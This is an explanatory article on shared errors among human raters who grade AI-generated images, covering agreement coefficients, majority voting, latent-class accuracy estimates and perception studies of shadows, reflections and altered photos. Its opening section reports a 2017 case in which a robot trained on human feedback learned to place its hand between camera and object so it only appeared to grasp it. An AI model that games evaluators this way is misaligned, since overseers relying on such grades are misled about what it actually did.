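# Shared human errors in grading AI-generated images and diagrams

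## What is a shared rater error in the grading of AI-generated images?

A shared rater error is a mistake that most raters make in the same direction when they grade the same AI-generated image or diagram. Developers use the grades from these human raters to compare models, train them and check automated graders.

An early case comes from robotics. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using human judgments. A person watched two short clips of behavior and picked the one closer to the goal, and a learning algorithm adjusted the policy (the program that chooses the movements) to win more approval. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping the object.

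A single camera flattens depth, so a hand holding an object can look nearly the same as a hand hovering in front of it on the same line of sight. Everyone who watches the clip sees the same picture, so adding evaluators would not have added information about depth. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. The post doesn't give the number of evaluators or how often they agreed, so the case shows that a viewpoint can mislead people who judge in good faith, but not how many it misled.

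Random error, unlike shared error, varies from rater to rater without pattern. One person clicks the wrong button, another looks away for a second, and over many ratings such slips tend to cancel. Christiano, Leike and colleagues allowed for this kind of error in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the 2017 paper behind OpenAI's post. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random, since people keep making some mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. Their contractors compared clips of one to two seconds and averaged three to five seconds per pair, so some slips were inevitable. This assumption doesn't account for shared errors. If the hand only seems to close around the object, the answers all lean the same way, and the statistics can't distinguish that consistency from knowledge.

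### Correct answers and consistent answers

Ground truth is the correct answer about an item, and it has to come from something other than the raters' opinion. For a bar chart, that source is the table of numbers behind the bars. For a shop sign, it is the wording in the prompt, and for the robot, it is the position of its hand in three dimensions.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel ratings give the same result, and validity is the degree to which ratings measure the intended property. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, gives the example of a bathroom scale that shows the same weight every time but is five pounds off the doctor's more accurate scale. The bathroom scale is reliable, but its error makes it less valid. Unreliable ratings cannot be very valid, but reliable ratings can still be wrong because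 people can agree on an incorrect answer. The post therefore recommends pairing agreement figures with tests on items whose answers are known. It also cautions that these answers often come from experts, who make mistakes too. An expert's answers are therefore a substitute for ground truth, and they can contain the same error that the test is meant to detect.

Detection rate and false alarm rate describe how well a rater finds defects. Suppose that 20 of 100 generated hands have the wrong number of fingers. A rater who flags 15 of those 20 has a detection rate of 75%. If the same rater also flags 8 of the 80 correct hands, the false alarm rate is 10%. Neither rate shows whether raters miss the same defects. With every rater's detection rate at 75%, a majority vote catches nearly all the missed hands if each rater misses a different five, but none of them if everyone misses the same five.

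### Facts and taste

Raters can share an error in this sense only on questions that have a right answer, such as how many objects are in a picture, or whether a label's spelling, a figure's geometry or a chart's values are correct. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) treat object presence, counting and spatial arrangement as factual skills of an image model, which raters can judge with a yes or no, and they put overall aesthetic quality on a graded scale. If most raters prefer the warmer of two sunsets, there is no further fact for them to be wrong about, and their preference may be just what the developer wants to know.

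Some questions look factual but are loosely defined, such as whether a photograph of a Lego figure with a Lego guitar contains a guitar. The Google paper uses this example to suggest that when experts disagree, the concept itself may lack a clear definition. In that case, a majority answer of "no" would be a convention about what "guitar" means.

A single grade often mixes fact and taste. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators chose between two images for the same prompt. They judged the images in a strict order of priority, starting with agreement with the prompt, then structural distortion, texture, and aesthetic appeal. When both images pass on the first two criteria, which Xu and colleagues call the common case for strong models, annotators decide on texture and appeal. But an image passes if the annotator sees no fault, so an annotator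 who misses a distortion may choose by looks when the images differ in fact. The recorded choice is then the same as if the distortion had not existed.

### How people grade generated images

The oldest grading method is the five-point scale. In *ImagenWorld*, a benchmark of 14 image models, Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) had three annotators score each image from 1 to 5 on prompt relevance, aesthetic quality, content coherence and artifacts (visual flaws such as extra limbs or gibberish text). Coherence includes many matters of fact. A chart titled "growth" should lose points if its values fall, and so should a drawing if a label points to the wrong part. The scale reduces all of this to one number per criterion.

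Pairwise choice is easier for the rater, who sees two images and picks the better one or, in some versions, declares a tie. The result is relative, so if both images show a clock with thirteen hours, the choice will depend on something else and won't reveal the error.

Yes/no checklists break the prompt into small questions. For "three apples on a white plate", one question is whether there are three apples. Eldesokey and colleagues used a language model to write the questions and linked them so that one could depend on another. For "a red car", the question about color makes sense only if there is a car.

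A rater can also mark where an image is wrong. In the same study, annotators painted over visual artifacts with a digital brush. For text inside images, they judged each expected word separately and could record any unexpected words in slots between the expected ones.

How much annotators agree depends heavily on the grading format. Eldesokey and colleagues had the same six annotators use different formats and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For artifacts, alpha was 0.39 with five-point scores and 0.82 with the brush. For text, it was 0.63 when annotators answered yes or no about the whole inscription, 0.81 when they used a five-point scale, and 0.89 when they graded each word.

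The study also counted images on which two annotators differed by at least 40% of the scoring range. For artifacts, the share of such images fell from 62.2% to zero with the brush. This is weaker evidence of agreement than the rise in alpha, because the brush score is the fraction of the picture that the annotator painted. To differ by that much, two annotators would have to paint areas that differ by at least 40% of the whole image, and in the study's later comparison of four models, the average painted area was half a percent or less. Alpha, however, measures only agreement among six people, all with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, and an artifact that all six missed would not lower it.

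### What developers do with the grades

The most visible use of human grades is ranking. Arena (2026) runs a public leaderboard based on visitors' votes in blind comparisons between images from competing models. On 29 November 2026, its text-to-image page showed 953,510 votes and 88 models. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led the art category with a rating of 1,422, 4 points ahead of the next model. Companies use these rankings in their announcements. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) also claims a gain of 91 points over the previous version in text rendering, a category in which a spelling can be right or wrong.

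Grades also train models, usually through a reward model: a model that learns from human ratings to predict them and then scores new outputs during training. With pairwise votes the usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each image a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If one image's score r is one point higher than another's, its predicted chance of winning the vote is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. With five-point ratings, training minimizes the squared difference between the model's score and the human one. Xu and colleagues tried both and preferred five-point ratings because that version showed fewer artifacts in a visual comparison of sample images. Both formulas use the human answer in place of ground truth, so the reward model learns an error that raters share as if it were a fact about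 the image.

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million Arena votes from April 2025 to June 2026. They first removed careless voters, which reduces random error but does not correct mistakes that careful voters share. They describe votes of this kind as "largely blind" to some properties, including whether the image contains every object in the prompt. They all work for the company that collects the votes, so they had little reason to exaggerate this weakness. Their finding does not prove that voters misperceive images, because a voter may notice that a requested teacup is missing and still choose that image because it is prettier. The effect on the reward model is much the same in either case, and Ban and colleagues responded by adding a checklist of 182,000 questions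 for 10,000 prompts.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and replies in text, answered those questions. Developers increasingly use such models as automated graders, and compare their judgments with people's before trusting them. In *Generation Navigator* (2026), a system that steers image generation step by step, the automated reviewer agreed with human choices on about 70.3% of the pairs that neither side called a tie, in a sample of 320 annotations from eight people. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues ran a larger check on Gemini-2.5-Flash. Its overall scores put images in the same order as the human ratings 78% of the time, slightly above the 76% agreement between one annotator and the others.

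Here too, the human answer is treated as the truth, so a grader loses marks for catching a defect that every rater missed. This makes gaps between model and human scores hard to interpret, as the detailed results from *ImagenWorld* show. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored artifacts 0.06 more generously than people did. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues conclude that it under-penalizes flaws such as unreadable text, which is plausible because people can point to the text. On prompt relevance, the model was 0.07 harsher than people. It may be too strict, or the annotators may have overlooked things that the prompt requested, and the difference in scores is not enough to tell which.

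### Where shared errors come from

Some shared errors come from the limits of perception, and the robot hand is the clearest example. The evaluators knew what a grasp was and had no reason to favor a false one, but they could not tell from the camera angle whether the grasp was real. People can also overlook something that is fully visible, even when they are paying attention to the task.

Raters can see an image correctly and still misgrade it because they share a false belief about its subject. In a hypothetical example, a generated diagram of the seasons shows Earth nearest the Sun in the northern summer, although Earth is actually nearest in early January. Raters who hold the common misconception that summer comes from being closer to the Sun will confidently pass this diagram and fail a correct one.

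The closest measurement concerns missing knowledge, which is easier to spot than a mistaken belief. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, annotators chose "Unsure" 63% of the time. Showing three reference pictures beside each image cut that to 2.5%. An "Unsure" button helps identify gaps that annotators recognize in their own knowledge, but it does little to reveal confident mistaken beliefs. Correct reference pictures could help with both. Software retrieved the pictures automatically in this study, however, and showing a wrong one to all six annotators could cause a shared error.

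A third source of shared error is an instruction or interface that misleads every annotator in the same way. In *ImagenWorld*, Gemini-2.5-Flash listed the objects that each image should contain, and annotators marked the ones that were missing or badly drawn. One of the benchmark's prompts requests a forest scene with bounding boxes around "animals such as deer, rabbits, and birds". If the list included all three animals, every annotator who followed it would fault a picture of only deer and birds, even though that picture satisfies the prompt. If the list left out the boxes, annotators could not mark them as missing, although they could still lower the general score for relevance. Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues do not report such a mistake, but the design makes one possible because every annotator works from the same list.

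Eldesokey and colleagues acknowledge that the brush has a limitation of this kind, because marking artifacts with it does not fully capture missing objects or missing parts of objects. Annotators can paint over an extra finger, but a missing finger leaves only background, so all six annotators may leave it unmarked even if each of them has counted only four fingers.

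## Why can raters agree with one another and all be wrong?

If six annotators all leave a missing finger unmarked, they agree perfectly about that part of the image. The usual agreement coefficients count this as a success, because they compare raters only with one another. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) explains that researchers rely on these coefficients anyway because, when there are no correct answers to check against, researchers can still check whether the annotation process gives consistent results.

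### What kappa and alpha measure

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, but it can mislead when they are looking for something rare. Artstein gives the example of a text of over 19,000 words, about 200 of which concern the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who each marked 200 different words would still agree on about 98% of the text without agreeing on a single gene.

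Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items the raters agree on. Pₑ is the share they would agree on if each labeled at random but at their usual rate. If one rater flags 10% of images and another flags 20%, they would both flag 2% by chance and both pass 72%, so Pₑ is 0.74. Kappa has the same scale as alpha, and for the two gene annotators it is about 0.

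Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the disagreement among the raters and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives the example of two observers, Meg and Owen, who label ten items 0 or 1 and differ on four of them, so Dₒ is 0.40. Their 20 answers include 14 zeros and six ones. Two answers drawn at random from that pool would differ 44.2% of the time, so Dₑ is 0.442. Alpha is therefore 0.095, which means that their agreement on six items out of ten is barely better than chance.

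Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if some skip items, and it can treat a disagreement between scores of 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5. For one set of ratings by four observers, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.74 by treating the values as unordered categories and 0.85 by treating them as evenly spaced points on a scale.

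Kappa and alpha are calculated entirely from the raters' answers, so an analyst could compute both without seeing the images. Pₒ and Dₒ depend on how the answers to the same item compare, while Pₑ and Dₑ depend on how often the raters use each label. If every rater swapped "defective" and "sound" on every image, neither coefficient would change.

### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose a batch of 1,000 generated images contains 300 with an obvious defect, 100 with a subtle one, and 600 with none. Each rater flags 95% of the obvious defects, 5% of the subtle ones, and 5% of the images with no defect. The raters work separately, and within each group, one rater's answer doesn't help predict another's.

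Two raters agree about an obvious defect if both flag it (0.95 × 0.95) or both miss it (0.05 × 0.05), which happens 90.5% of the time. For the other images, the probability that both flag a defect is 0.05 × 0.05, and the probability that neither does is 0.95 × 0.95. The sum is the same, so the raters agree on 90.5% of the whole batch.

Each rater flags 285 obvious defects, 5 subtle ones and 30 sound images, or 32% of the batch. Chance agreement is therefore 0.32² + 0.68² = 0.565, and

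κ = (0.905 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) = 0.78.

According to Artstein, computational linguists generally accept agreement values above 0.8 as reliable, and somewhat lower ones in some circumstances. A project manager might well accept 0.78, even though each rater missed 95 of the 100 subtle defects and about 91 of the roughly 632 images both passed are defective.

If the raters also catch subtle defects 95% of the time, they still agree on 90.5% of images. Each now flags 41% of the batch, which lowers chance agreement to 0.516 and raises kappa to 0.80.

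| | Raters who miss subtle defects | Raters who catch them |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, subtle defects | 5% | 95% |
| Detection rate, all defects | 72.5% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Agreement between two raters | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between two raters' errors | 0.61 | 0 |

The difference of 0.02 in kappa is about one standard error for a sample of this size. Even in a much larger sample, it would not show that the raters missed defects, because kappa also depends on how many defects there are. If the 100 subtly defective images were sound, the first pair's ratings would follow the same pattern, with the same agreement and the same kappa of 0.78, but the raters' detection rate would be 95%.

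The last row of the table does separate the two pairs. Calculating it requires the correct answers, because an analyst scores each rater's answer as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlates the two raters' scores.

A single coefficient for a mixed batch can also hide low agreement on the items raters find difficult. Artstein describes a study in which four annotators rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 overall, but only 0.097 for the evasive replies, which made up about half of the data. He compares this to two people estimating the weights of elephants and mice. They may be unable to tell a heavy elephant from a light one, or a heavy mouse from a light one, and still agree almost perfectly on the mixed group.

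He recommends calculating agreement separately for each homogeneous part of the data. This would help in the example of the 1,000 images, because on the 700 without an obvious defect, kappa is 0 for the raters who miss subtle defects and 0.68 for those who catch them. A kappa of 0 would give a developer reason to worry, but the developer could not be sure of the cause, because kappa would also be 0 if all 700 images were sound and every flag was a slip. Someone would also have to separate out the images with obvious defects without using the ratings being tested.

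### Why more raters may not help

If each rater independently has a 5% chance of flagging a subtle defect, a majority of three raters will flag it only 0.7% of the time (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³), because at least two of them must flag it. With five raters, the probability falls to 0.1%.

The same three-rater majority vote removes most of the random error. It raises the detection rate for obvious defects from 95% to 99.3% and cuts false alarms from 5% to 0.7%. Two separate panels of three would agree on 98.6% of the images, with a kappa of 0.97, even though each would miss about 99 of the 100 subtle defects. The extra raters make the results more consistent, which makes the shared error harder to notice.

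A theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 shows how most raters in a group can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose that voters choose independently between two answers, and each is right with the same probability. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if that probability is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. When each voter is right 40% of the time, those figures fall to about 25% and 2%.

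A vote decides one image at a time, so the theorem's requirement that each rater be right more than 50% of the time applies to each image separately. The raters in the example are right about 86% of all images, but their chance of being right about an image with a subtle defect is only 5%. A majority of three is right about 89.4% of the batch. Adding more raters cannot raise the expected figure above 90%, because the other 10% of the images have subtle defects.

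A majority vote can also discard the answers of the few people who noticed a defect. Suppose raters flag 20% of subtle defects but only 1% of sound images. A majority of three would catch about 10% of the subtle defects. If the developer instead reviewed every image with at least one flag, that review would cover 49% of the subtle defects and 3% of the sound images. Uebersax (1989), in *Validity Inferences from Interobserver Agreement*, a note for the research organization RAND, gives formulas for combining ratings more accurately than a majority or unanimity rule. But these formulas can't help in the original example, because those raters flag subtle defects and sound images equally often.

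Developers often average scores instead of counting votes. Let each rater's error have variance σ², and let the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n errors consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding raters shrinks the second term but not the first. With ρ = 0.3, the mean of ten raters has a variance of 0.37σ², the same as the mean of about 2.7 independent raters (1/0.37). A hundred raters are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and no panel can be equivalent to more than 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

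A developer cannot estimate ρ from the correlation between raters' scores, because real differences between images also make accurate raters' scores correlate. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every rater scores every image half a point too high, the mean is half a point too high for any n, and the variance does not change. A constant bias cancels when a developer compares two models, but if one model makes more of the mistakes that people overlook, its scores are inflated more than the other's.

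### When agreement gives an estimate of accuracy

Agreement between raters does tell us something about their accuracy. Uebersax shows how to use it to estimate the accuracy of yes/no ratings, both for traits that are either present or absent and for traits that vary by degree. Depending on how the ratings were made, the result is either a direct estimate of accuracy or only an upper bound.

*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes an earlier result by Uebersax that explains the bound. The analyst uses a latent-class model to infer two hidden groups of items from patterns in the ratings. The analyst then treats one group as truly defective and the other as truly sound, and calculates how often each rater's judgments differ from that classification. If the groups match the truth, the calculation estimates the raters' accuracy directly.

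If they do not, the inferred error rates cannot be higher than the true ones, provided two conditions hold. First, each rater's inferred miss rate and false alarm rate must add up to no more than 100%, the total that random guessing would give. Second, within each inferred group, the raters' answers must not depend on whether an item is truly defective.

The 1,000 images meet both conditions. Raters grade images with subtle defects just as they grade sound ones, so the model would separate the 300 images with obvious defects from the other 700 and estimate a detection rate of 95%. The true rate is 290 out of 400 defective images, or 72.5%.

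Spencer gives real cases in which the gap is as large or larger. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests and also had a more trustworthy reference diagnosis. The model's estimate of one test's false alarm rate, based on agreement between the tests, was 12.9%, but the rate measured against the reference diagnosis was 40.1%.

In another case, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about poor grades. The model estimated that only 2.1% of those who had received a D or an F failed to report it on the first question, but the registrar's records showed that 26.2% did. A graduate who leaves out a bad grade once will probably leave it out again, and the model counts graduates who consistently do so as having no bad grades. Here the three answers came from the same person rather than from different raters judging the same image, but the statistical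 problem is the same.

### Agreement in image evaluation

For years, image-generation researchers rarely reported how well their raters agreed. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers, most of them from computer-vision conferences between 2017 and 2022. Of the 20 that included a human evaluation, 18 gave the number of images or other samples, four gave the number of ratings per sample, and none reported an agreement coefficient such as kappa or alpha.

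Practice has improved since then, and some researchers now use agreement to choose between grading formats. Eldesokey and colleagues compared the five-point scale with the brush for grading artifacts in images that three models generated from 30 prompts. Annotators agreed far more with the brush. The 95% confidence intervals for alpha were 0.27 to 0.50 for the scale and 0.56 to 0.89 for the brush. These intervals do not overlap, so the gain in consistency is unlikely to be due to chance.

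But the study did not measure accuracy, because Eldesokey and colleagues neither planted defects in the images nor compared the annotators' marks with an independent record of where the defects were. They compared the formats by alpha, by the frequency of extreme disagreement, and by how quickly alpha settled as they added annotators. They also checked how many people a full evaluation needs. Scores from four annotators ranked the models much as scores from all six did, with a correlation above 0.8 for every skill. This check also used the annotators' own opinion as the standard, so the scores could match even if all six had overlooked the same defect.

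The brush score is incomplete even as a measure of agreement, because two people who paint equal areas in opposite corners get the same score. The study's sample maps ease this concern, since annotators overlapped strongly on clear defects and less on doubtful ones such as reflections. A few images with large flaws could also account for much of the high alpha. The wide confidence interval is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

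Marking flaws with a brush may well be more accurate than rating images on a scale, because annotators have to find each flaw before they can mark it. To test this, researchers would need images with a record of every defect. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, ranks agreement with a trusted standard as stronger evidence than agreement between coders, but adds that such standards are rarely available. He is writing about coding documents, where the right category often depends on interpretation. Factual questions about generated images, such as the wording of a sign or the values in a chart, are often easier to settle.

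### What low agreement can reveal

When a question has one right answer and two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of images, their error rates add up to at least 30%, so their average error rate is at least 15%. A developer can therefore tell from low agreement on a factual question that some raters are making mistakes, without knowing any of the answers.

Low agreement can also indicate vague criteria. Otani and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate 200 images, half real photographs and half generated by Stable Diffusion. One version of the task used typical labels for a five-point scale. The other used more specific questions and labels, such as whether the image looked AI-generated or real. With the specific wording, alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for the match between image and caption.

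They then gave the specific version to four groups of workers with different qualifications. Half of the images were real photographs, so the results also show how well each group could tell real photographs from AI-generated images.

| Workers | Alpha for realism | Median time | Mean realism score, real photographs | Mean realism score, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with a good work record | 0.11 | 12 s | 4.78 | 3.81 |
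| Same, in an English-speaking country | 0.39 | 16 s | 4.43 | 2.83 |
| Same, after a short skills test | 0.37 | 20 s | 4.32 | 2.71 |
| Adults with the platform's "Master" status | 0.53 | 25 s | 4.58 | 2.65 |

The workers with the lowest alpha were the fastest, and Otani and colleagues suspect that they were not paying attention. These workers also separated real from generated images least well, so their low alpha was a useful warning. Their average gap was 0.97 points, compared with 1.6 in the two middle groups and 1.93 among the Masters. Four groups are not many, but the pattern fits carelessness as the main problem, since random answers reduce both agreement and accuracy.

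Careful people may also disagree because the task is hard. When Otani and colleagues used the Masters for a larger evaluation, alpha for realism was 0.41 on ordinary captions but 0.13 on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts with long texts, rare words and misspellings. They suggest that the annotators struggled with the complex prompts and the models' serious failures. If so, replacing the annotators might not improve agreement much.

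A developer who treats agreement as a goal in itself can lead annotators to make the same mistakes. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, that agreement can be high because guidelines are oversimplified or biased, or because tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments. Experts with similar backgrounds may also agree because they share a bias. Suppose that annotators keep disagreeing about hands, and the developer tells them to flag a hand only if it has more than five fingers. This rule would probably raise measured agreement, but every annotator who followed it would pass a hand with four fingers.

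## Which errors in pictures do most people fail to see?

People miss some errors even when they know what to look for. These differ from errors that annotators pass because of a badly worded rule, such as a four-fingered hand, which they could have caught by counting the fingers. Shadows, reflections and perspective are useful test cases because they follow strict geometry, so whether a scene is possible doesn't depend on what observers think. Researchers can also build faulty scenes on purpose.

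Farid and Bravo (2010), in *Image forensic analyses that elude the human visual system*, showed 20 observers computer-generated scenes of simple geometric objects. The shadows in each scene came from either a single light or two different light positions. With unlimited time, the observers spotted 95.5% of the scenes whose shadows ran in opposite directions. On the other scenes, such as those with both lights on the same side of the room, they scored 52.8%, when guessing would give 50%. They did little better with mirror reflections, at 55.7%.

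Observers did even worse, scoring at or below chance, when perspective partly cancelled the skew in a distorted picture. A flat picture's outline looks slanted when people view it at an angle, and a skew in the opposite direction can offset some of that slant. Observers may have scored so low because the distorted picture then looked more regular than a correct one.

### Guessing and agreeing on a wrong answer

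Raters agree more often when an image misleads most of them than when they are guessing. If a share p of raters answers a yes/no question about the image correctly, two raters picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 50%, they agree half the time, which is the minimum.

A developer can't tell from an average score whether observers guessed at random or made the same mistakes. Observers who guess at random will score about 50%. If half of the scenes are faulty, observers who accept every scene will also score 50%, but they will agree perfectly. Farid and Bravo's 52.8% is evidence that people have trouble with subtle shadow errors, but not that they would disagree about them. A score below chance is more informative, because observers must favor the wrong answer on some scenes.

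Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure a rater's ability to tell faulty images from sound ones separately from the rater's readiness to call an image faulty. In the standard model, each image gives the rater an impression of how wrong it looks. These impressions vary, forming one bell curve for sound images and another for faulty images, which has the same width but a higher average. The rater's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations.

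The rater says "faulty" when the impression passes a cutoff. Response bias, written c, is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to that cutoff. Both numbers follow from the detection rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A rater with a d′ of 0 cannot tell faulty images from sound ones. An unbiased rater is right about 69% of the time with a d′ of 1 and about 84% of the time with a d′ of 2. A rater with a positive c leans toward accepting images, and one with a negative c leans toward rejecting them.

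In the earlier example of 1,000 images, raters flagged 5% of the subtle defects and 5% of the sound images. Their d′ for subtle defects is 0, the same as if they had tossed coins, but their c is 1.64, which is a strong bias toward accepting images. That bias is why they agreed on 90.5% of those images. With the same d′ and no bias, they would have agreed on half.

### Shadows and reflections in city scenes

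Nightingale, Wade and colleagues ran seven online experiments with detailed computer-generated street scenes for *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (2019). In the first, a lamppost had either its correct shadow or one copied from a version of the scene with the light further to the left or right. Each of the 102 participants judged four scenes, two of which had the wrong shadow.

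The task was easier than ordinary grading. Participants first saw the lamppost highlighted for four seconds, and a yellow dot then marked its base, so they did not have to find the suspicious object. They also did not have to work out which property to check, because they were asked whether the lamppost's shadow was consistent with the others. They knew that the scene had a single light source, and they had unlimited time to decide.

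Participants judged only 46% of the inconsistent shadows correctly, compared with 75% of the consistent ones. Nightingale and colleagues report a d′ of 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.59) and a c of 0.29, which indicates a bias toward answering "consistent". Calculating d′ from the overall percentages gives about 0.57. The published figure is probably lower because it averages over individuals, each of whom saw only two scenes of each kind.

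Participants' confidence did not predict whether they were right about the shadows, so asking raters how sure they were would have done little to help a developer find their mistakes. The size of the error mattered more, since participants were somewhat more likely to reject a shadow that pointed further from its correct direction.

In three more experiments, participants chose the shadow's position themselves. When they could rotate it freely around the lamppost, they placed 51% of the shadows within 10 degrees of the correct direction. When they could also change its size, the figure was 46%. Nightingale and colleagues then rendered physically plausible shadows and asked 114 people to pick the right one from 11 versions. They picked it 25% of the time, compared with the 9% expected from guessing.

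These position tasks are especially useful for finding shared errors because each misplaced shadow is off in a particular direction. If the mistakes were purely random, people would place shadows too far left about as often as too far right. In the free-rotation task, the share placed too far left was 20 percentage points higher than the share placed too far right. Participants tended to place the shadow too far left in one of the four scenes and too far right in another, and a new group choosing from the 11 versions showed the same two tendencies.

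The last three experiments used reflections. A street sign stood beside a mirrored building front, and its reflection was either correct or copied from a version of the scene in which the sign stood seven meters further forward or back. The 79 participants were right half the time. They called 58% of the correct reflections and 58% of the incorrect ones inconsistent, so their d′ was almost exactly 0.

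Nightingale and colleagues then changed the camera angle and moved the reflection by ten meters, and accuracy rose to 73%. When they went back to seven meters at the new angle, it fell to 62%. People can therefore detect a faulty reflection if the error is large enough and the camera angle is favorable. A forensic analyst can detect even small errors by drawing straight lines between objects and their reflections, but participants did not seem to do this by eye.

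Mistaken beliefs about mirrors may contribute too. Nightingale and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people studied a plan of a room and predicted where someone walking across it would first see their own reflection. Participants consistently chose a point before the walker reached the edge of the mirror, which is too early for the walker to see it. A rater with this belief could accept an impossible reflection even after examining it carefully.

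### Altered photographs

Real photographs contain more detail than rendered scenes, and that detail could either hide an error or make it look out of place. Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) tested this in *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* They airbrushed faces, added or removed objects, bent the geometry of buildings and trees, changed shadows, or did all four in the same picture. Each of 707 participants saw ten photographs, half of them digitally altered, and said whether each had been altered.

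Participants correctly identified 72% of the original photographs and 60% of the altered ones. When they said a photograph was altered, they also had to point to the altered area on a grid of nine boxes. They located 45% of the alterations, compared with 24% expected by chance, so some correct answers did not come from seeing the change.

In a second experiment, Nightingale and colleagues took new photographs and asked 659 people to point to the area most likely to have been altered, even if they thought the picture was genuine. The bias toward accepting photographs as genuine disappeared. Participants detected 65% of the altered photographs but also rejected 42% of the originals, up from 28% in the first experiment. The researchers suggest that the pointing task encouraged people to look more closely, since they spent an average of 14 seconds longer on each photograph. The new photographs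 could also explain part of the change.

Participants often answered one of the two questions correctly and the other incorrectly. In 18% of the trials with an altered photograph, they correctly called it altered but pointed to the wrong place. In another 10%, they called it genuine and then pointed to the right place. A grading form that records only a verdict would count the 18% as successes, although the rater had not found the defect.

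### Which of these errors would raters share?

The table below gives the results for sound and faulty images separately. The last column gives the estimated kappa for two raters on a batch in which half the images were faulty. The estimate assumes that, within each experiment, all the sound images were equally difficult and all the faulty images were equally difficult.

| Task | Sound images judged correctly | Faulty images judged correctly | d′ | c | Expected kappa |
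|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 75% | 46% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Reflections, original view, moved 7 m | 42% | 58% | −0.01 | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Reflections, new view, moved 10 m | 72% | 75% | 0.91 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| Reflections, new view, moved 7 m | 68% | 55% | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Altered photographs, 2017, pointing only after "yes" | 72% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Altered photographs, 2017, pointing every time | 58% | 65% | 0.56 | −0.07 | 0.05 |

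A developer who saw any of these kappas would know the ratings were unreliable. On average, these tasks mostly produced disagreement, and the biases were far weaker than in the example of the 1,000 images. But even a weak bias matters if the developer responds to the disagreement by adding raters and taking a majority vote. Participants accepted 54% of the inconsistent shadows. If each rater independently had a 54% chance of accepting any such scene, a majority of 101 raters would accept a faulty scene about 79% of the time.

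The estimates also don't account for differences between images. If people lean one way on some images and the other way on others, they will agree more often than the table's estimates indicate, and some of that agreement will be on wrong answers. The two street scenes with opposite left and right leanings suggest that such differences exist.

Participants noticed a reflection that was seven meters out of place more often when it had been moved forward than when it had been moved back. With the new camera angle, the odds of a correct answer were about three times as high for the forward version. If both versions were equally common, participants detected the error roughly 69% of the time in the forward version and 41% in the backward one. Most participants would then have missed the error in the backward version.

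This asymmetry disappeared when the reflection was ten meters out of place. Nightingale and colleagues suggest that perspective explains the asymmetry, because the same movement covers less of the picture when it happens further away. The 2017 photographs fit this idea. In the second experiment, more people tended to notice an alteration when it changed the pixels more, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was only 0.34 in the first experiment, where file compression made the pixel measurements less accurate. People never saw the originals, so they could not have compared the two versions, but many of them had trouble with the same small alterations.

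Farid and Bravo's skewed pictures belong in the same group as the backward reflections whenever observers scored below chance on them. The subtle shadows and mirror reflections in their study are harder to classify, because an overall score near 50% could come from guessing or from shared biases that happened to be right about half the time.

### AI-generated images

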